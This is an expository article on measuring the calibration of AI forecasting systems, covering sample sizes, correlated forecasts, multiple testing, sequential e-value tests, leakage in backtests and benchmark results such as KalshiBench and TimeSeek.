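In theory, training a multicalibrated predictor takes more data when some groups are small. The data needed by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows with 1/γ to the power 1.5, where γ is the smallest group's share of the cases. Shrinking that group from 10% of the cases to 1% therefore multiplies the requirement by about 32. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that reaching an average error of ε takes, at best, about 1/ε³ examples if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, and about 1/ε² for plain calibration, which a constant forecast of the base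 rate can achieve. Halving the error thus takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration, compared with four times for plain calibration. These results apply to training a predictor, and checking a finished one on a few groups chosen in advance is a simpler problem.

### How many forecasts a test needs

If a fraction f of n independent forecasts come true, the standard error of f is √(f(1 − f)/n), and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of f. The interval runs from 84% to 96% for the 100 short-range forecasts and from 61% to 79% for the 100 long-range forecasts. Neither interval contains the stated 80%, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

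The formula is an approximation that works badly in small samples. If 20 out of 20 events happen, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while an exact binomial interval runs from 83% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and illustrates the problem with a 20-question test of language models.

The same reasoning gives the number of forecasts needed to detect an error of a given size. Suppose a system says 90% and the events really happen 80% of the time. An evaluator wants a two-sided test with a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated system and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting this error. A formula is available in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency:

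N = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ)²

Here p₀ is the stated probability, p₁ is the true rate and δ is the gap between them. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the numerator is 0.588 + 0.337 = 0.925. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 85.5, so the evaluator needs 86 independent forecasts. That number is slightly too low, since an exact binomial test with 86 forecasts has a power of about 76%. NIST's correction adds 1/δ, which raises the number to 96.

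| Stated probability | True rate | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 50% | 40% | 194 |
| 7% | 20% | 42 |
| 7% | 2% | 153 |

Halving the gap from 10 points to 5 nearly quadruples the number of settled forecasts needed. The last two rows apply to forecasts like FutureSearch's 7% chance of halving the rate of colds. It would take 153 settled forecasts of 7% on comparable questions to tell whether such events happen 2% of the time rather than 7%.

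Each number in the table is for forecasts at one stated probability. A record of 86 forecasts spread from 5% to 95% has only a few near 90%. A fitted slope like Le's makes better use of such a record because every forecast helps to estimate it, but fitting a slope assumes that the error follows a simple pattern across the whole range.

Passing a calibration test means very little when there is too little data. A system whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time would still pass an exact test on 20 such forecasts about four times out of five.

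### Forecasts that fail together

All these numbers assume independent forecasts. Ten questions about share prices on the same Friday are not independent, since one market crash could settle all of them the same way. The standard adjustment is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of questions in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of forecasts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the evaluator who needed 86 independent forecasts needs about 241. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal sample when groups have 25 members.

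Correlations in AI tests can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend repairs to industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so the test's thousands of questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. For a model that gets 75% right, the margin of error grows from 1.2 points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate the top three models.

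An evaluator can also estimate the uncertainty without assuming a value for ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the observed correlations within groups to the usual formula. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess.

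Clustered resampling serves the same purpose for measures with no convenient formula, such as ECE. The evaluator draws whole groups of questions at random from the record, with replacement, until there are as many groups as in the original. The evaluator then recalculates the measure, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares language models' research ideas, did this with 200 groups of six comparisons. The intervals became 11–27% wider, and the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

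In Le's market data, thousands of trades can depend on a single election. Resampling whole events gave standard errors about 50 times as large as treating trades as independent did. By that measure, a million trades carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. Roughly half of the variation in slopes between subjects, horizons and trade sizes turned out to be noise. On Polymarket, large political trades seemed to have more compressed prices than small ones, with a difference in slope of 0.28 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.54. When Le resampled whole markets, the interval widened to include zero, running from −0.31 to 1.12.

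The evaluator still has to decide which forecasts to group together. A polling error common to several elections would make the forecasts for all of them fail together, even though the questions may look independent. If every forecast dates from the same three months, resampling can't show how the system would have done in another period.

### Testing many groups

A developer who checks calibration for five subjects at four horizons runs 20 tests. Suppose the system is perfectly calibrated in every group. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

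The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then uses a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. The number of forecasts needed to tell 90% from 80% rises from 86 to 155 per group, or 3,100 in all. With a design effect of 2.8, the total is about 8,700 forecasts, all stated at 90%.

Other corrections are less strict. Holm's method applies the 0.25% threshold only to the smallest p-value, then 5%/19 to the next smallest and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never detects fewer errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, which suits a developer looking for weak spots to investigate. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models,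 combines corrections for multiple tests with clustered errors. According to its documentation, most published evaluations report a number with no error bar.

Testing many times can also make a system look better than it is. A developer can check 20 subjects and advertise the one with the best result. Choosing among different bins can have the same effect. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common calibration test in medicine, compares the expected and observed numbers of events in each bin. It gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the 100 forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%, so their apparent overconfidence could be chance. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. The p-value for a single set of predictions ranged from 0 to 0.91, depending on which reasonable bins were used. A developer who could choose the bins afterwards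 could therefore get almost any verdict. Developers can guard against this by publishing the groups and bins before the outcomes are known.

### Testing as outcomes arrive

The track record of a live system grows a few outcomes at a time, and its developer will probably check it often. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) points out that the usual tests are valid only for an evaluation period chosen in advance. Someone who tests every month and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms far more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

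E-values solve this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1. The system gives an event a probability P, and the sceptic chooses a different probability q before the outcome is known. In Henzi and colleagues' version for yes-or-no events, the sceptic's money is multiplied by q/P if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − P) if it does not. If P is correct, the expected multiplier is

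P × q/P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)/(1 − P) = q + (1 − q) = 1,

so the sceptic can't expect to make money. The amount the sceptic has at any time is the e-value. A result called Ville's inequality says that, against a calibrated system, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks.

For example, suppose the system keeps forecasting 90% and the sceptic bets that the true rate is 80%. The sceptic loses 11% of the money each time an event happens and doubles it each time one doesn't. If the true rate is 80%, the sceptic needs about 75 forecasts on average to reach $20.

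The bets also show that pooling short-range and long-range questions can hide miscalibration. On the same 200 forecasts of 80%, a sceptic who bet on 90% for every short-range question and 70% for every long-range one would have turned $1 into about $650, while one who bet on 70% for every question would have ended with less than a cent.

In practice, the sceptic has to learn what to bet from earlier outcomes, which makes the test slower. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) used this approach in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, testing forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Nine statistical models, none of them a language model, produced the forecasts, which had horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Each forecast was a whole distribution, so the sceptic bet on PIT values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated.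 For instance, if earlier values had clustered near 0 and 1, the sceptic bet that the next one would fall there too.

One model's month-ahead forecasts for the euro area passed a standard calibration test on the full record, with a p-value of 0.815. The e-value, which measures evidence against calibration, stayed near 1 for most of the period, then climbed from late 2022 to about 19 million. The forecasts had been well calibrated for years but were much too narrow during the surge in inflation. The test on the full record did not detect this because it pooled the good years with the bad ones.

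Calibration also differed by horizon. Here are the results for one widely used type of model, a Bayesian vector autoregression, in Switzerland:

| Horizon | Largest e-value | E-value sufficient to reject calibration at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 203 | 100 |
| 3 months | 1.0 | 299 |
| 6 months | 30 | 487 |
| 12 months | 3,640 | 675 |

The test rejected calibration at 1 and 12 months but not in between. Another model, a distributional random forest, did badly for Switzerland only at the shortest horizon, with an e-value of 12 million at one month and 2.4 at three. A good result at one horizon therefore doesn't show that forecasts are calibrated at another, even when the model and the quantity are the same.

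The thresholds rise with the horizon because long-range forecasts overlap. A year-ahead forecast made in February covers 11 of the same months as one made in January, whose outcome is still unknown. Grob and colleagues therefore split the year-ahead forecasts into 12 series, each with one forecast a year, and average the e-values. The Swiss record has about 300 monthly forecasts, but each series has only about 25, and the first ten in each are a warm-up without bets. AI systems that forecast a year ahead have the same problem, with much shorter records.

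A low e-value at a long horizon is weak evidence of calibration. Swiss inflation forecasts based on a rolling average of past inflation reached an e-value of only 9.3 at 12 months, although a standard test gave a p-value of 0.004. The standard test probably exaggerates the evidence because it ignores the overlap between forecast periods. The e-value can also fall while forecasts are still bad. In the United States, one model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, and the sceptic lost money for a while because they kept betting on the old error.

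### The minimum content of a calibration claim

A reader can judge a calibration claim only if it includes the system version, the dates, the scope, the horizon, the number of independent cases and an interval. An adequate claim about an imaginary system might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | One named model with the same prompts and search tools throughout |
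| Dates | Forecasts from January to June 2026, with all outcomes known by the end of July |
| Scope | Decisions by central banks |
| Horizon | 30 days |
| Independent cases | 240 forecasts of 90%, ten on each of 24 meetings; with a correlation of 0.2, equivalent to about 86 independent forecasts |
| Interval | 204 events happened, or 85%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 93% |

Miller likewise recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. If the developer also tested other subjects, it should report how many, so that readers can allow for the possibility that it picked one where the system did well by chance.

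The interval contains both 80% and 90%, so the system could be overconfident by 10 points or well calibrated. If the developer had treated all 240 forecasts as independent, the interval would have run from about 80% to just under 90%, and a system that may be well calibrated would have failed the test. The record is not evidence about the system's forecasts of elections, or of interest rates a year ahead.

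## Retrospective tests on questions already settled

Collecting 240 forecasts about 24 central bank meetings takes months, because the evaluator has to wait for the banks to meet. A backtest avoids the wait by using questions whose outcomes are already known. The evaluator gives each question a past forecast date, often the day the question opened. The system forecasts using only information from before that date, and the evaluator can score the forecast immediately.

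Settled questions are plentiful. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 of the more than 600,000 settled Polymarket questions available. A developer can also rerun the same questions after every change to a system, which is impossible with live forecasts.

A badly calibrated system can look well calibrated if information about the outcomes reaches it, a problem called leakage. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance to 100 events, of which 70 happened. Partial information in its training data leads it to give 80% to another 50 events, all of which happened. In total, 120 of the 150 events happened, which is exactly 80%, so the test hides the 10-point overconfidence that the system will show on questions about the future.

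In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the problems with backtests to unreliable knowledge cutoffs, search tools that reveal later information, and biased selection of questions.

### Unreliable knowledge cutoffs

The usual safeguard is to test a model only on events after its stated knowledge cutoff. But developers publish that date to warn users that later information may be missing, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit that this could have been a lucky guess, since the press was already discussing a November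 visit in October.

A stated cutoff can also be too late. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021. The model is then forecasting from older knowledge than the evaluator thinks, although this kind of error doesn't leak outcomes.

Some evaluators use events from before the model's training cutoff and tell the model to ignore information from after the forecast date. This instruction seems to change a model's claims about its knowledge more than its use of that knowledge. When GPT-5 had to answer as of a past date, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions with nine models on 470 settled Metaculus questions and found that the instructions did not make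 a model behave like one that really doesn't know the outcome.

A better defence is to use only questions that settled at least a few months after the model's stated cutoff, or after its release. Even the release date is not completely safe if the developer later updates the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt for Claude that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

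A wider margin after the training cutoff leaves fewer questions and shorter horizons. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test of 300 questions from the Kalshi exchange. Nel used only questions that closed after 1 October 2025, to avoid the cutoffs of five models, and the sample spans 46 days. Even so, the test had no real margin, because two of the models had stated cutoffs in October 2025. If a model's training data ends six months ago, its year-ahead forecasts can't yet be backtested fairly, however many questions are available. The problem is getting worse as developers train on more recent data and replace their models sooner.

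### Leakage through search

A system that searches the web needs a second safeguard, since a search can return the outcome even if the model doesn't know it. Evaluators often rely on the search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 settled Metaculus questions. They searched for pages dated before each question opened and had a language model grade about 100 pages per question for later information. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

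Later information got past the date filter in several ways. For a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal later information, as with a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

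To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only the pages that had major leaks, it improved to 0.108. This difference probably exaggerates how much leaks inflate a typical backtest, because all 93 questions had a page that gave away the answer and the model saw the leaky pages without the clean ones. The model that made the forecasts also graded the pages, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

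The order of search results can also leak information about later events, even if every page is correctly dated, because search engines rank old pages using what people care about now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The strongest defence is to search a frozen copy of the web, saved before the outcomes were known, although some hindsight remains if a present-day search engine ranks the saved pages. A cheaper option is to have a second model remove results that mention later events. *OracleProto* (2026) describes such a filter and reports an audit of 10,000 results that passed through it, of which 1.37% still leaked. If leaks were independent, a forecast that used 50 pages would have about an even chance of including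 at least one. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking the system's reasoning as well. The method splits the rationale for a forecast into separate claims, dates each one, and has the model try again if any claim comes from after the forecast date.

### Biased selection of questions

Choosing only settled questions can give away answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the backtest is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no". A question on whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can settle by 2024 only if the war has broken out, so the answer must be "yes".

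This bias distorts calibration even if the system never exploits it. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within ten years, and 30 of the events do happen, five of them in the first year. A forecaster who gives each event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. But a backtest after one year can include only the five questions that have settled, all of them "yes", so the same forecasts look far too low. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a well-known set by Halawi and colleagues had settled early in this way, as had at least 10% in another set. Testers can avoid the bias by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test.

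Questions written after the fact have a different bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from news articles is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a reader can guess from the question alone that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, and it got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right with no access to news. Some question sets include altered versions of each question with the opposite answer. This reduces the bias, but many of the questions are still too specific to be realistic.

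Even fair questions may not represent what a user cares about. Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices and sports, and half of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated came from a database of armed conflicts. Filtering a sample also changes it. Karkar and Chopra (2025) collected about 10,000 market questions for *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* and kept 392 after removing thinly traded, personal and trivial ones, such as a daily coin flip.

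The questions in a test may also all depend on one large event. A system forecasting 2025 from September 2024 could assume that one party would win the American presidential election and answer every political question accordingly. It would have roughly an even chance of beating a calibrated system that allowed for both results. If an evaluator tests many systems over one period and picks the best, the winner may be an overconfident system that guessed right. Such a system is less likely to keep guessing right if the evaluator tests over several periods, each with its own forecast date.

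### Resolved Market Forecasting

In their backtest, Resolved Market Forecasting, Li and colleagues gave six models the text of 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, in nine subject groups, and asked for a probability for each. The models had no access to search or market prices. Four were versions of Anthropic's Claude and two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Newer models have superseded all six, so the results are better evidence about how to read a backtest than about current systems.

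On roughly 1,500 questions that settled on or after 30 June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of these questions that came true would have scored 0.216, and the Claude models improved on that score by 11% to 15%. The larger Qwen model, at 0.210, was not clearly better than the constant forecast, and the smaller one, at 0.234, was worse.

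The newer Claude models did not score better than the older ones on the same questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017.

Li and colleagues describe the later questions as "post-cutoff", but 30 June 2025 is earlier than the stated cutoffs of three of the four Claude models. Sonnet 4.6's is January 2026, and at least 480 of the 1,152 later questions it answered had settled by then. Any leakage seems to have helped little overall, because every Claude model did slightly better on the later questions than on questions from 2024 and before. But there are signs of recall on prominent events. Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.026 lower on heavily traded markets than on thinly traded ones among the older questions, but 0.019 higher among the later ones.

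Murphy's decomposition helps to explain why scores improved on the later questions. These are the figures for Opus:

| Part of the Brier score | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Outcome variance | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones on the later questions, which worsened its score by 0.014. Its score still improved overall, partly because its probabilities matched observed frequencies better (0.011). The largest change (0.018) had nothing to do with the model: the outcomes were more lopsided and so easier to forecast.

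Miscalibration made up only 0.012 of the later score. Perfect recalibration would have reduced the score to 0.181 at best, still much closer to the constant forecast's 0.216 than to zero. Opus without search did poorly mainly because it had too little information about individual questions. Its calibration was not especially good either, since an average squared gap of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

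The differences between subjects were much larger than those between Claude versions. The table gives Brier scores on the later questions for subjects with more than 20 such questions. Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to about three quarters of the questions in each group.

| Subject | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.166 |
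| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.190 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.170 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.205 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.200 |

For Opus 4.1, the gap between the weather and sports scores is 0.082, about nine times the largest difference between Claude versions. Li and colleagues break down the Opus score only for all subjects together. The subject scores therefore mix calibration with discrimination and question difficulty, so the gap does not show that the model is better calibrated on weather.

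Results for subjects with few questions are weak evidence. Geopolitics was the best of these subjects for Opus 4.1 and the worst for Opus 4.6, on the same 34 questions. Finance and entertainment had only 14 questions each, and the Claude models' finance scores ranged from 0.101 to 0.218. The four models also tended to make large errors on the same later questions, with an average correlation of 0.75, so their agreement about a subject should not be counted as four independent results.

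### Tests where the reported number is ambiguous

The calibration scores in KalshiBench are much worse, but some models seem to have misread the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". Nel reports an ECE of 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.28 and 0.40 for four other models, and concludes that all five are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

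GPT-5.2, which had the worst ECE, answered "yes" to 69 of the 300 questions, yet its supposed probability of "yes" was at least 50% on 299 of them. Its numbers were probably, in most cases, its confidence in whichever answer it gave. They average 80%. If they are treated as probabilities of "yes", they are about 40 points too high, because the events happened 40% of the time, and this gap accounts for the model's entire ECE of 0.395. But its answers were right 65% of the time, so if the numbers are its confidence in those answers, it was overconfident by only about 15 points. The other three models with a high ECE show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

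The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is more trustworthy, because its answers and probabilities roughly agree. The model was overconfident at both ends of the scale. Of the 20 events it gave a chance of 90% or more, 14 happened, and of the 36 it gave a chance of less than 10%, 7 happened. Its Brier score of 0.227 was about 6% better than a constant forecast.

The same ambiguity affects Karkar and Chopra's results. They asked four models for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score, then treated the score as the probability of "yes". In one example, a model answers "no" with a score of 0.34, apparently the probability of "yes". In another, it answers "no" with 0.85, which makes sense only as confidence in the "no". On geopolitics, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the answers right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, its Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34, because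 a right answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1.

The FOReCAST benchmark departs further from the ordinary meaning of calibration. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) assembled 2,256 settled Metaculus questions and tested small, old models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They compared each model's confidence on yes-or-no questions with a target derived from the human crowd's last forecast, not with the outcome. The target is 50% if the crowd gave the correct answer a 50% chance, but only 70% if the crowd gave it 90%. A model that copied the crowd's 90% would be penalized as if overconfident. The benchmark's Brier scores, which range from 0.32 to 0.82, are not comparable with ordinary ones and are not evidence that a model's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

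An evaluator can avoid these problems by asking only for the probability that the event will happen, as Li and colleagues did, and scoring it against the outcome.

### Football forecasts logged before the matches

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) avoided leakage by recording forecasts before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, so it is a live test and a useful check on backtests. Seven models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, with and without web search.

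The probabilities showed no consistent bias. The models gave draws an average chance of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were draws after 90 minutes. With so few matches, a sizeable error is still possible: the 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high. Schröder and colleagues also averaged the seven models' probabilities before checking calibration, which can hide errors in opposite directions. A second study of the same tournament, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), found that four agents made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration.

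The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast from 0 to 1. Schröder and colleagues ranked these ratings separately for each model and set of conditions, because the models used the scale differently. The model's favored result occurred in 50% of matches in the least confident group and 73% in the most confident group. Between these groups, the Brier score fell from 0.620 to 0.423, compared with 0.667 for a forecast that gives all three outcomes equal chances.

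Self-rated confidence therefore ranked the forecasts, but a rating of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of being right. The ratings may not add any information beyond the probabilities themselves. A match between a strong team and a weak one is easier to forecast, and a model could rate its confidence highly just because it had given the strong team a high chance of winning. To test whether the ratings measure how well supported a probability is, an evaluator would have to compare forecasts with the same probability but different ratings.

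Agreement between models was not a reliable guide either. Before the tournament, each of the seven models predicted the group winners under four sets of conditions. All 28 forecasts had Portugal winning its group, but Colombia won it.

### Whether any subject is reliably well calibrated

None of these studies establishes that language models in general are well calibrated on a particular subject. Calibration on geopolitics looks promising in Karkar and Chopra's results, which cover 25 questions on each of six subjects. The table includes only the two models whose scores show no obvious sign of the mix-up over confidence. It gives each model's ECE without news, then with up to ten news excerpts from before the question opened.

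| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Finance | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Sports | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Most of these differences could be noise. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made five forecasts at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would have an ECE of about 0.15 on average. The ranking of subjects also changes with the information available. On the same 25 questions, sports was Claude 3.7's worst subject without news and tied for its best with news. News helped on some questions and caused errors on others. For a question about whether applications to "MATS" would open in March, one model correctly interpreted "MATS" as an academic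 program without news, but as the Mid-America Trucking Show when given news excerpts.

Comparing raw Brier scores between subjects can be misleading because some subjects are easier to forecast from the base rate alone. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.172 on 24 election questions and 0.193 on 83 sports questions, where lower is better. Only 21% of the election questions came true, and a constant forecast of 21% would have scored 0.165. For sports, a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.227. Relative to these constant forecasts, the model's skill was about 15% on sports and slightly negative on elections.

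Subject labels are partly arbitrary. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) assigns a market that fits several subjects to the first one that matches, which in practice means the first alphabetically. A question about the economic effects of an election could count as economics in one study and politics in another.

The best evidence for calibration on a single subject comes from football, but it covers only one tournament and uses probabilities averaged over seven models. A stronger test would fix the subject labels in advance and report calibration separately for each model and subject. By the earlier calculation, it would need at least 86 independent forecasts near 90% in each subject to tell whether those events happen only 80% of the time. Even the 243 sports questions in Resolved Market Forecasting may not include that many, because their forecasts are spread over the whole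 range of probabilities.

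## Tests at different distances from the outcome

A good record on one-week forecasts is weak evidence about one-year forecasts. Suppose a president's approval rating is 45% and moves at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point a week. After one week, it will almost certainly still be above 40%. Over a year, the weekly moves add up to a standard deviation of √52, or about 7.2 points, and the chance that the rating will be above 40% at the end falls to 76%. A system that wrongly assumes a weekly standard deviation of 0.7 points also gives nearly 100% at one week, so its one-week record doesn't reveal the mistake. At one year it gives 84%, which is 8 percentage points too high.

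Base rates also change with the horizon. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year and the risk is constant, its chance of happening in a given week is about 0.4%. Among 200 one-week questions about such events, about one event would happen, and a system could score well by answering "almost certainly not" every time. The risk may also vary over time, so a base rate from quiet years can be good enough for next week but badly wrong for a year that includes a war or a surge in inflation.

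Long-range outcomes are scarce, too. A system that makes a one-week forecast every Monday has about 50 scored forecasts by the end of the year. If it makes year-ahead forecasts instead, it has none, and those that come due in the second year cover heavily overlapping periods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also points out that a government agency may have stopped reliably measuring the forecast quantity by the time a long-range forecast comes due.

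### Questions that settle early

Scoring only the questions that have settled so far biases live records as well as backtests. For example, an evaluator might have 100 questions on whether an event will happen within a year, each with a true chance of 20%. If the risk is constant through the year, each event has a 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or 5.4%, chance of happening in the first three months, so about five will have happened by then. Those questions have settled "yes" and none has settled "no" yet, so correct forecasts of 20% look far too low.

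The bias persists after the first deadlines pass. Suppose a developer adds 100 such questions every month. After a year, the first 100 have reached their deadline, with 20 "yes" and 80 "no". The 11 later batches have added about 114 answers, all "yes", so 134 of the 214 settled questions are "yes", or 63%. After three years the figure would fall to about 23%, so early settlement distorts the records of new systems most.

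The wording of a question can reverse the bias. A question on whether a prime minister will still be in office in a year can settle early only as "no", so good forecasts of 80% would look much too high if only questions that had settled early were scored.

The remedy is to score all the questions that opened in the same period together after their deadline, regardless of when each one settled. Paleka and colleagues recommend this rule for backtests, and it also applies to live records. Dropping the questions that settled early would create the opposite error. Without the five events from the first three months, only 15 of the remaining 95 would happen, or 16%.

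A developer can still learn something sooner by asking the system for a separate probability for each of several dates. If the system gives 5% for three months and 20% for a year, the evaluator can score all 100 of the 5% forecasts after three months, but those scores are evidence only about the three-month forecasts. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench's dataset questions this way, with eight dates for each.

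### The same markets at five checkpoints

Questions due in a week usually differ from questions due in a year, so comparing their scores mixes the effect of the horizon with that of the subject. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) avoided this in *TimeSeek* by testing models on the same questions at several points in time. They chose 150 yes-or-no markets on Kalshi, 30 each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. Ten models forecast every market at five checkpoints, from just after it opened to just before it closed. Each model did so once with web search and once without, which produced 15,000 forecasts. The models were not given the market prices.

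Lee and colleagues measured skill relative to the market price at the same moment. A positive number means the model's Brier score was better than the market's. These are the results with search for five of the models:

| Model | Opening | 25% of market's life | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
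| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower (better) than the market's at opening but 83% higher just before closing. Four of the ten models beat the market at opening, but none came close to matching it just before closing.

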